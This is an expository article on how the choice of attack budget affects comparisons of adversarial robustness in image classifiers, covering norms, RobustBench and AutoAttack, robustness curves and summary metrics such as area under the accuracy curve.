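# Choosing attack magnitudes for fair comparisons of adversarial robustness

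## How the size of an attack decides what a comparison shows

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed classes such as "cat", "ship" or "lorry". An altered picture that makes the classifier go wrong is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation. People often see no difference between the original and altered pictures, even side by side.

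Researchers measure a model's robustness by attacking it on a set of test images and counting the images it still classifies correctly. The count depends on the model, on the quality of the attack, and heavily on how far the attack may move each image from the original. Researchers choose that distance. Many papers use these counts to claim that one model, architecture or training method is more robust than another, so the choice of distance can decide which one appears more robust.

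Attacks need a limit because an attacker who could change anything might paint a dog over a picture of a cat, and a classifier that then answered "dog" would be right. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For images, the capability is usually a cap on the size of the perturbation. The cap is meant to keep changes small enough that the picture's true class stays the same, so a changed answer must be an error.

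### Measuring a perturbation

A digital image stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour as a number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes one step on the original scale equal to 1/255. This is why many papers write attack sizes as 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255.

A perturbation lists the change to each value in an image, and a norm reduces that list to one number. Suppose an image has only four values, and a perturbation changes them by +3, −4, 0 and 0 steps of 1/255. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change, here 4/255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(3² + 4²) = 5 steps, or 5/255. (The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes and gives 7/255.) If the attacker instead changes all four values by 4 steps, the ℓ∞ norm stays at 4/255 because the largest change is still 4 steps, but the ℓ2 norm rises to √(4 × 4²) = 8 steps, or 8/255.

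The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms differ much more on real images. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, about 55 times the ℓ∞ norm.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attack may make under the stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attack change every pixel value by up to eight steps in either direction. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), earlier literature gives no rigorous reason for the popular ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 (roughly 8/255), only the requirement that the true label stay the same, which many other values also meet.

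### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and two kinds of attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at ε is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation up to ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it through the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. Call that size d\*(x) for image x, and set it to zero if the model is already wrong on the clean image. Then

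ρ(ε) = (number of test images with d\*(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test images).

Suppose a test set has five images, and the smallest perturbations that fool the model on them are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 12, in units of 1/255. Clean accuracy is four out of five, or 80%. The model still classifies three images correctly at ε = 2, two at ε = 4 and one at ε = 8. The robustness curve plots ρ against ε, and it never rises as ε grows.

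For a large neural network, nobody can compute d\*(x) exactly in practice, so attacks search for it. A weak attack misses perturbations that exist, which makes the measured robust accuracy too high.

A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and searches for any perturbation within that budget that makes the model misclassify the image. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point inside the budget and computes how the model's loss, a measure of its error, changes with each pixel value. It then moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value outside the budget back in, and repeats. The result for each image is whether the attack succeeded. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image, with no preset ε, and the result is a distance.

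As Carlini and colleagues point out, a researcher can run a minimum-norm attack once, sort the distances, and read off robust accuracy at any budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for every budget or, as in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a binary search on ε for each image, so testing only one ε saves work. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) runs four fixed-budget attacks against every model, all at 8/255, the default setting of a software library. The paper lists this among its limitations and calls a sweep over ε the most informative check missing from its design.

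### Ceiling and floor

If ε is tiny, every model's robust accuracy nearly equals its clean accuracy, so the comparison ranks the models by how well they classify unperturbed images. This is called the ceiling effect. The floor effect occurs when ε is so large that the attack almost always succeeds and every model's accuracy drops to zero or to the level of random guessing. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into a solid grey square, at which point no classifier could do better than guessing.

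*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) gives an example of the floor. Durgule used a small network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey 28 × 28 images of clothing in ten classes. He attacked the network with 20 steps of PGD from three random starts, under the ℓ∞ norm, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1 (25.5/255 and 51/255). The normally trained model had a clean accuracy of 91.61%, but under attack it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly at either budget.

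Those two zeros show only that the model's breaking point is below 0.1. A network that needed perturbations three times as large before it failed could have scored the same. The budget was probably much larger than necessary, since the normally trained model's failures cluster right after the first of the 20 steps.

The same two budgets work well for other models in the study. Durgule also trained the network on attacked images (adversarial training), once with ε = 0.1 and once with ε = 0.2. These models score 72.98% and 75.26%, respectively, at a test budget of 0.1, but 8.35% and 68.24% at 0.2, so the gap between them grows from about two points to about sixty. Whether a budget drives accuracy to the floor thus depends on the model as well as on ε, and a budget that is useless for comparing one pair of models may be the most informative one for another pair.

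The floor also appears at much smaller budgets. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) compares several ways of controlling a training penalty for image classifiers. Under AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks, accuracy was near zero at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and the learned controller brought no added benefit. A benefit would have been hard to detect at that budget, because when every variant scores about zero, equal scores are little evidence that the variants are equally fragile.

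A finer measure does not always help to distinguish two attack budgets. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that one vision-language-action model (a system that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements) completed no tasks at either 4/255 or 8/255. To tell the two budgets apart, the researchers measured how far the attack pushed the robot's actions from their normal course. The average deviation per step was 1.510 at 4/255 and 1.536 at 8/255, a difference within the measurement error. They concluded that 4/255 is already well past the point where the model collapses.

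### Two models that swap places

Even when accuracies lie between the ceiling and the floor, the choice of budget can change which model scores higher. The table gives the percentage of test images that two invented ten-class models, P and Q, classify correctly at five ℓ∞ budgets.

| ε (in 1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 94 | 80 | 62 | 30 | 4 |
| Model Q | 84 | 76 | 66 | 46 | 14 |
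| P minus Q | +10 | +4 | −4 | −16 | −10 |

P leads by four points at 2/255 and Q leads by four points at 4/255. If accuracy falls linearly between the tested budgets, the curves cross at 3/255. A paper that tested only at 2/255 would call P more robust and one that tested only at 4/255 would call Q more robust, though both papers' measurements would be correct.

P and Q swap places because small perturbations overturn more of P's correct answers. Out of every 100 clean images, P classifies 94 correctly and Q 84. Perturbations of at most 2/255 overturn 14 of P's correct answers and 8 of Q's. At 4/255 the totals are 32 and 18, which puts Q ahead. Q resembles a model after adversarial training, which often lowers accuracy on clean images. In Durgule's study, clean accuracy fell from 91.61% to 86.02% and 84.43% for the two models trained on attacked images.

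The outer columns are less informative than they seem. At ε = 0 there is no attack, so the ten-point gap is a difference in ordinary accuracy. At 16/255 Q still leads by ten points, but both models are near the lowest possible accuracy and the gap has already begun to shrink. Averaging over the whole range, for example with the area under each curve, would avoid having to pick one column, but someone would still have to decide where the range ends.

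### Three tasks that need different budgets

Which ε is sensible depends on what the researcher wants to compare, and papers do not always keep the possibilities apart.

To compare attacks on one model, a researcher needs a budget small enough that attacks can fail. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested three ℓ1 attacks, APGD, FMN and SLIDE, on a range of classifiers. Against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, they succeeded on 96.04%, 95.98% and 90.80% of the images that the model classified correctly when clean, so APGD and FMN were nearly tied. Against a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a budget of 20, the same attacks reached 63.50%, 76.00% and 71.12%, and the differences were clear. For adversarially trained classifiers, Shirian et al. raised the budgets so that attacks would neither succeed nor fail on almost every image.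 Each model can have its own ε here because comparing attacks on one model doesn't require comparing scores between models.

Comparing models on one dataset removes this freedom, because a reader will assume that all of them faced the same threat. Durgule's three models show how hard it can be to choose one budget that suits every model. Both budgets that put the normally trained model's score at the floor are still informative about the other two models. A budget small enough to keep the normally trained model off the floor might leave the others at the ceiling.

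The same ε may not pose the same threat on different datasets. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether models of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are inherently more robust than models of CIFAR-10. They attacked both with a simple one-step method over the same ℓ∞ range, from 0 to 0.3, because with unequal ranges any difference might come from the strength of the attack. The CIFAR-10 models were less robust. But Carlini and colleagues observe that people can often still read an MNIST digit under noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. If so, in the top third of the shared range the CIFAR-10 models were tested on mostly unrecognisable images, while the MNIST digits were often still legible. Kunhardt and colleagues also warn that too high an upper end drives accuracy towards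 chance, and some of their CIFAR-10 curves rebound in this way.

The alternative is a separate budget for each dataset. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for a subset of ImageNet, so the MNIST budget is about 19 times the CIFAR-10 one and 60 times the ImageNet one. Each budget may well be sensible for its kind of image, but comparing robust accuracy across the three datasets would still require an argument that the budgets are equivalent in some respect.

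### Five views on choosing ε

Researchers choose attack magnitudes in five main ways. RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models, attacks competing models at the same ε so that results from different laboratories are comparable. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend reporting the whole robustness curve, because results at a single ε don't show where curves cross. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, set the range of ε by how models respond. They choose the smallest ε so that training against it barely reduces accuracy, and the largest so that training against it greatly reduces accuracy or the attacked images confuse human viewers. Others choose each attack's ε so that accuracy falls by the same amount, then compare whatever else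 differs. Still others base ε on the images, using either what people can notice or the distance between images of different classes. Risse and colleagues put the smallest such ℓ∞ distance at 0.88 for MNIST and 0.27 for CIFAR-10.

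## The case for one agreed budget for every model

Researchers who favour one agreed budget treat it as part of the threat model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as accuracy against a stated set of perturbations, so the number has no meaning apart from that set. If one laboratory attacks its model at 4/255 and another attacks a rival model at 8/255, the two scores measure accuracy against different sets, and the difference between them is little evidence of which model would better resist a given attacker.

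A shared ε also prevents authors from choosing the value that favors their own method. When two robustness curves cross, as those of P and Q do, an author who can choose ε freely can make either model look better. Risse and colleagues use such crossings to argue for whole curves, but the crossings are also a good reason to use the same ε for every model.

A single budget also saves computing time. Croce and colleagues report that their standard attack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor for a mid-sized CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ norm, and 15.1 hours for one under ℓ2. Repeating the attack at ten budgets could take several days per model.

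### RobustBench

RobustBench is the main practical example of this view. Croce and colleagues built it because, after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, it was often unclear which defences worked. It ranks image classifiers on public leaderboards, each with a fixed norm and budget. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255.

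Fixing the budget would achieve little if authors could still run a feeble attack, so RobustBench also fixes the attack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, and each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to overturn:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual training loss;
2. the same method with a different loss, which divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by another gap between scores, so that a model cannot weaken the attack just by rescaling its outputs;
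3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class;
4. Square Attack, which sees only the model's outputs and does not use gradients (the information about how the loss changes with each pixel).

An image counts as robust under AutoAttack only if all four of its attacks fail. Nobody has to tune the attacks for a particular model, so the people testing a defence cannot make it look good by tuning them badly. One published defence had a claimed robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues then got 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. After this case they added an automatic warning that appears when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. They also exclude models with zero gradients, randomness, or an optimisation loop at test time, because no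 standard attack reliably measures their robustness.

Croce and colleagues, who support a common budget, criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for testing defences under threat models they were not trained for and with excessively large perturbations. RobustBench therefore keeps ℓ∞ and ℓ2 models on separate leaderboards, with threat models that match the ones used in training. This works as long as authors train at the leaderboard's values, which they did not always do. On the RobustBench site of late 2020, six CIFAR-10 entries carried a note that they used 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255. One of them ranked just above a model that scored 0.06 points less, a gap small enough that the difference in budget could explain it.

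The main benefit of one agreed budget is that results can be compared across years and laboratories. The CIFAR-10 model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the 2018 paper from which adversarial training with PGD largely derives, has 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255. According to Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, an index page that reproduces the project's documentation, the best 2019 entry near the top of the list reaches 59.53%, and the current leader, published in 2024, reaches 73.71% with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Because the budget is fixed, none of this gain comes from testing later models against smaller perturbations, though some of it comes from changes other than better training methods, since later models are often much larger and many use extra data.

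The leaderboard has slowed down. In early 2026 Ecosyste.ms listed the last code change as eleven months old, and none of the fifty best CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ came from a paper later than 2024. In June 2026 Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of robustbench* still listed a release from about three years earlier as the newest. But researchers still use the convention. In July 2026 Scionis and colleagues called AutoAttack the de facto standard, even though they consider evaluation at a fixed ε brittle, and two of the 2026 papers already described, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* and *CÆNL*, attacked their models at 8/255.

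### Where the customary values came from

Croce and colleagues used thresholds "established in the literature" instead of deriving their own. They gave the usual justification that the true label should stay the same within the budget.

Budgets had not yet settled in 2018. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* used 4/255 as its main ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 and also reported results at 2/255 and 8/255. Dimitris Tsipras and Aleksander Mądry, who both co-wrote it, had also worked on the 2018 paper whose CIFAR-10 model is on RobustBench's 8/255 leaderboard, so researchers in one group were using different budgets for the same dataset at about the same time. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* also states that the right set of perturbations depends on the domain. Its ordinary MNIST budget of 0.3 is also on its list of deliberately large budgets, which it describes as large enough to change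 an image's true class.

Public models probably did much to standardize attack budgets. Croce and colleagues note that researchers routinely tested new ℓ∞ attacks on downloadable MNIST and CIFAR-10 models from just two teams. To compare a new attack with published scores on those models, researchers had to use the same budget. By 2020, Risse and colleagues could list a few usual values for each dataset.

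| Dataset | *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) | Usual values listed by Risse and colleagues (2020) | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 (76.5/255) | 0.1 and 0.3 | no leaderboard |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | not used | not listed | 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 0.005 (about 1.3/255), on a subset | not listed | 4/255 |

All budgets in the table are for the ℓ∞ norm. The CIFAR-10 values are whole steps of the 8-bit colour scale, each double the one before, while the MNIST values are round decimals that do not fall on whole steps. The values seem to have been chosen more for convenience than on the basis of measurement.

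### Few papers gave reasons

Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single threshold, five used an arbitrary number of two or more, and only five looked at a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, a technique that gives each image a radius within which the prediction provably holds, so a full range of thresholds comes with the method. In the fourth, the range followed from a theoretical bound. Only the fifth was designed to measure robustness empirically over the whole range. Risse and colleagues also knew of nobody who had given reasons for the customary thresholds. The sample is small and covers about a year, but the 2023 review *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* made much the same complaint.

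A defender of one agreed budget can accept that its exact value is somewhat arbitrary. Car safety bodies crash every car at an agreed speed, and a slightly different speed would have served about as well, because the results are comparable as long as every car is tested the same way. I think this argument works for the narrow purpose of keeping scores comparable, but it does not help if the ranking of models depends on the budget ε, because then the choice of ε determines which model ranks first.

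An agreed budget stops authors from choosing a test that favors their model, but once they know the budget, they train for it. Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves for models trained at a fixed threshold and found that, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the slope changed at about the training threshold. They cautiously suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting, since training can push the model's decision boundaries just past the agreed value, which lowers the error there without making the model more robust in general. RobustBench has good reasons to match the test to the training threat model, but doing so measures each model at the budget where this effect would most inflate its apparent robustness.

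### Is 8/255 too strong?

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) make the sharpest criticism of the benchmark's numbers. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks, an architecture common on the leaderboard, without any defence, and ran AutoAttack against them under the ℓ∞ norm at five budgets. They also measured how often an attack both fools the network and escapes a detector. The detector splits an image, or the network's internal responses to it, into spatial frequencies and uses a simple classifier to decide whether an attacker has altered the image.

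The table gives attack success in per cent. The "with detector" row uses the version of the detector that reads the network's internal responses. CelebA-HQ is a set of celebrity portraits, which Lorenz and colleagues sorted into four hair colours and shrank to three sizes.

| ε (in 1/255) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.14 | 56.39 | 94.41 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, with detector | 11.80 | 18.79 | 15.11 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
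| CelebA-HQ, 32 × 32 pixels | 10.91 | 27.70 | 68.26 | 99.43 | 100 |
| CelebA-HQ, 64 × 64 pixels | 28.14 | 69.94 | 99.31 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA-HQ, 128 × 128 pixels | 61.98 | 98.02 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack changes nearly all predictions at 2/255, a quarter of the leaderboard's budget of 8/255. With the detector, its success rate peaks at 1/255 and falls almost to zero at 8/255, because large perturbations are easy to detect. DeepFool and the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which are designed to find small perturbations, evade the same detector 47.00% and 40.67% of the time, respectively. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, and worry that such a benchmark could hold back defences that would be useful in practice.

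This concern seems partly right. In late 2020, four of the published defences on the leaderboard scored between 0.00% and 1.35% at 8/255. Those scores don't show whether the defences were worthless or gave real protection at 2/255.

The success rates on undefended networks are weaker evidence against the benchmark, since its purpose is to compare defended ones. Defended models can still differ widely where undefended ones score zero, as they did in Durgule's study, and the leading entries on the CIFAR-10 list range from below 60% to nearly 74%. The detector results also need care because the attacks targeted only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool it too. The measure also ignores false alarms. If the test held equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported F1 score (which combines missed attacks and false alarms) implies that the detector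 also flagged about 6% of the clean images at 8/255.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and they never claimed that the benchmark imitates a realistic attacker. They warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment and ask users to consider what their own application requires. They defend ℓp robustness partly on other grounds, such as its uses in transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and interpretability. The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles suggest. Lorenz and colleagues ask whether 8/255 is informative about practical risk, while RobustBench mostly uses it to rank defences.

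### Image resolution

In the CelebA-HQ rows, the attack at 1/255 succeeds on 27.70% of the smallest portraits and 98.02% of the largest. The ℓ∞ norm caps the change to each pixel value at the same amount whatever the image size, but larger images give the attacker more values to change. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 values, compared with 3,072 at 32 × 32. Lorenz and colleagues trained a separate network for each size, so some of the difference may come from the networks. Still, the rise is large and steady, and it supports their warning that results on small images such as CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger ones. It may also be a reason to give ImageNet a smaller budget than CIFAR-10.

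Resolution also varies between models on one leaderboard, since ImageNet classifiers shrink and crop photographs in different ways before classifying them. Croce and colleagues kept 4/255 for all of them, arguing that the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. They treat input resolution as a design choice like the architecture. This position is coherent, since a model that is easier to fool because it takes larger images should get a lower score. Their results also give some support to comparisons across datasets. Models that were more robust on CIFAR-10 were also more robust, at the same budget, on three related datasets, CIFAR-10.1, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10-C. But all of these datasets use 32 × 32 pixel images, so the result does not answer the objection about resolution.

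### A smaller shared budget for distilled datasets

Some newer subfields also use one agreed budget, but with a different value. Dataset distillation, for example, compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class so that training takes little compute. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, compare the robustness of models trained on such sets. They follow the protocol of an earlier benchmark, DD-RobustBench, and use an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 for every attack except AutoAttack, which they treat separately. This budget applies to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and six subsets of ImageNet. They stress that clearly specified budgets matter for fair comparison, but give no reason for this value in the main text.

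The results suggest a reason to use 2/255 rather than 8/255. With ten synthetic images per class on CIFAR-10, the four methods compared keep between 13.09% and 29.12% robust accuracy under PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the same methods keep between 0.97% and 3.83%. At 8/255, most of these scores would probably be near zero. The Tiny-ImageNet scores are already close to zero at 2/255, so it is hard to use even that value for both datasets.

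The smaller budget makes these scores hard to compare with RobustBench's, but some comparisons are still possible. Robust accuracy never rises as ε grows, so the leading RobustBench model, which scores 73.71% at 8/255, must score at least that at 2/255, where it is clearly more robust than the best distilled model. If a distilled model had scored 80% at 2/255, we could not have told from the two published scores which model was more robust at either budget.

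## The case for reporting robustness over all budgets

Measuring one model's robust accuracy at 2/255 and another's at 8/255 gives a single point on each model's curve of robust accuracy against attack budget. If researchers published the whole curves, a reader could compare a distilled model with a RobustBench model at any budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed such curves in *Adversarial Robustness Curves* to replace "point-wise" measures, which score a model at a single ε.

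### A distribution of breaking points

Risse and colleagues define the curve through robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a mistake. For a model f, a distance d, and a random image x with true class y,

R(ε) = P(there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y).

R(ε) is one minus robust accuracy, taken over the whole population of images instead of a finite test set. An image x counts towards R(ε) once ε reaches its breaking point d\*(x), the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the model on x. R(ε) is therefore the share of images whose breaking point is ε or less, which is the cumulative distribution function of d\*.

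The drop in accuracy between two budgets is therefore the share of images whose breaking points lie between them. The invented model P falls from 62% to 30% between 4/255 and 8/255, so 32 of every 100 images break in that interval, compared with 20 for Q. Two models can have the same score at 8/255 even if one's surviving images all break at 9/255 and the other's don't break until 30/255.

Göpfert and colleagues also define a margin curve, which counts the images on which an attacker can change the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. This curve starts at zero for every model, while the robust error starts at the model's ordinary error rate. A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has a margin curve that stays at zero, which is a good reason not to use that curve alone.

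Reporting robustness over all budgets still requires choosing a norm. Göpfert and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, switching between the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms only stretches the robustness curve horizontally. With curved decision boundaries, the shape can change too. In one of their examples, every point lies at an ℓ2 distance of exactly 1 from a parabolic boundary, so the ℓ2 curve jumps from zero to one at a single budget, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves climb in steps. The choice of norm can affect comparisons even between linear classifiers, because each has its own stretching factor. Risse and colleagues give an example of two linear classifiers whose curves cross under ℓ2 but not under ℓ∞.

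### One run or many

A minimum-norm attack traces the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget in one run, while a fixed-budget attack has to run once for every point. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) presents this as an advantage of FAB, now the third attack in AutoAttack. But AutoAttack doesn't use this advantage, because it reports only whether the model still classifies each image correctly at a fixed budget.

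Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe an attack, FMN, that finds its own ε for each image:

1. It starts from the clean image and estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The estimate is the gap between the score of the correct class and the best wrong score, divided by how fast that gap shrinks as the pixels change.
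2. It sets ε to this estimate, moves the image in the direction that shrinks the gap, and pulls the perturbation back inside ε and the valid pixel range.
3. If the model now errs, FMN stores the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and reduces ε by a small percentage. If the model is still right, FMN raises ε, using a fresh estimate if it has never succeeded on this image and a small percentage if it has.
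4. It repeats the last two steps with ever smaller percentages, so that ε zigzags around the breaking point and settles there.

An attack that isn't given the budget in advance can still match or beat one that is. Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with PGD on two undefended ImageNet networks, with 1,000 queries for each attack. PGD was given the budget in advance and FMN was not. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004 (about 0.1/255), FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 55.2% of images and PGD on 51.0%, while both fooled a VGG on 49.0%. But the networks were undefended and the budget was tiny, and on adversarially trained models a fixed-budget attack may have a small advantage. At RobustBench's ℓ∞ budgets, Scionis and colleagues found that AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more, on average, than their combination of minimum-norm attacks.

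Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget ε until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on the perturbation, any attack should eventually succeed, because it can turn the image into one of another class. If the curve levels off above zero, the attack is probably broken, and accuracy at a single ε would not reveal this.

### How badly two curves can disagree

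Risse and colleagues prove that there is no general limit to how often two robustness curves can cross. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive budgets, there exist a data distribution and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every budget in the first set, and the other has the lower robust error at every budget in the second.

The construction needs only points on a line. Suppose we want one classifier to be more robust at budgets 2 and 8 and the other at budget 4. The first classifier's boundary is at −8 and the second's is at +8. Each predicts class 1 to the right of its boundary and class 0 to the left. Of the data, 40% is at −11 in class 0, 20% is at 9 in class 1, and 40% is at 14 in class 1. Both classifiers label every clean point correctly.

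The class 0 points lie 3 away from the left boundary and 19 from the right one, so attacks on them within these budgets can lower only the left classifier's accuracy. The class 1 points lie 1 and 6 away from the right boundary and at least 17 from the left one, so attacks on them can lower only the right classifier's accuracy. Robust accuracy, in per cent, is as follows.

| Budget | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
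| Boundary at −8 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Boundary at +8 | 80 | 80 | 40 |

Because each class fixes the curve of one classifier, whoever designs the data can make either curve drop just before any budget at which it ought to lose. With more budgets the recipe is the same, with drops that alternate between the two curves. (The printed proof swaps the labels of the two classifiers and misplaces some points, but the argument works once a reader corrects this.)

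The theorem is about artificial data, so it doesn't show that trained networks behave this way, though Risse and colleagues also found crossings among real CIFAR-10 models. Many crossings can't all be large, because robust accuracy never rises with ε. If two models alternate in the lead over K budgets, with a gap of at least g points at each, the lower of the two accuracies must drop by at least g points from each budget to the next. K × g therefore can't exceed 100, so the gaps over ten budgets can't all be more than ten points. In the construction by Risse and colleagues, the gap is 20 points with one budget in each set and about 2.4 points with ten. One wide crossing, like that of P and Q, is therefore a greater danger to a comparison than many small ones.

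### Averaging up to a chosen limit

If one curve lies above another at every budget, the ranking needs no ε. When curves cross, a researcher who wants a league table must reduce each curve to a number. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the area under the accuracy curve, which they abbreviate to AUAC:

AUAC = (1/ε_max) × ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max.

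This is the average robust accuracy against an attacker whose budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and ε_max. With linear interpolation between the tested budgets, P averages (94 + 80)/2 = 87 from 0 to 2/255 and (80 + 62)/2 = 71 from 2/255 to 4/255, so its average up to 4/255 is 79.0. The table gives the averages for P and Q at three values of ε_max.

| ε_max (in 1/255) | 4 | 8 | 16 |
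|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 79.0 | 62.5 | 39.75 |
| Model Q | 75.5 | 65.75 | 47.9 |

P has the higher average when the upper limit is 4/255, and Q does when it is 8/255. The averages are equal at 6/255, so a researcher who prefers P could stop at 5/255. With averaging, the ranking still reverses, but at 6/255 instead of 3/255, so the upper limit still needs a justification.

Bouniot and colleagues use an upper limit of 16/255 because larger perturbations become visible to people, and one of 30/255 because beyond it people no longer recognise the class of the image. Both reasons are sensible, but in one case the two limits rank versions of the paper's defence differently. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under PGD, setting the defence's tuning parameter σ to 10 gives an area of 44.69% up to 16/255, against 44.26% for σ = 1. Up to 30/255, σ = 1 leads by 29.69% to 28.09%. The differences are small,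 but researchers often choose between variants of a method on differences of this size.

The unnormalised area equals the average over the test images of d\*(x) or ε_max, whichever is smaller, so ε_max caps how much any single image can contribute. In the earlier test set of five images, the breaking points were 0, 1, 3, 5 and 12. With ε_max = 8, the last one counts as 8, the average is 17/5 = 3.4, and dividing by 8 gives an AUAC of 42.5%.

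Pintor and colleagues summarise each model by its median breaking point, the budget at which half the images fail. The median needs no cap, and one extremely robust image can't move it. It is about 5.5/255 for P and 7.2/255 for Q. But it describes only one point on the curve, and it is zero for any model that gets fewer than half the clean images right, as can easily happen with many classes. Which model has the larger median can also depend on the norm. Pintor and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ∞ attacks and another trained against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞-trained model had the larger median under ℓ∞ (0.040 versus 0.024) and the smaller one under ℓ2 (0.69 versus 0.91).

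### What happens without a cap

Dropping the cap would avoid the need to choose one, but it would give an infinite area to a classifier that answers "cat" to everything. With ten equally frequent classes, this classifier's robust accuracy is 10% at every budget, because no perturbation changes its answer. If Q's accuracy reaches zero at 20/255, the "cat" classifier's area overtakes Q's once the cap passes about 79/255.

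The same problem has already distorted research on randomised smoothing, where researchers often report the average certified radius. This metric averages the guaranteed radius over all images, counting misclassified ones as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a classifier that always predicts the same class can reach an arbitrarily large average if the radius is computed from enough noisy samples per image.

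Their example compares two classifiers on two equally frequent classes. One always gives the same answer. The other is correct on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, which is clearly more useful. With 50 noisy samples per image, the constant classifier has the higher average, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples it falls behind, 0.750 against 0.756, but with 200 it leads again, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead with more samples.

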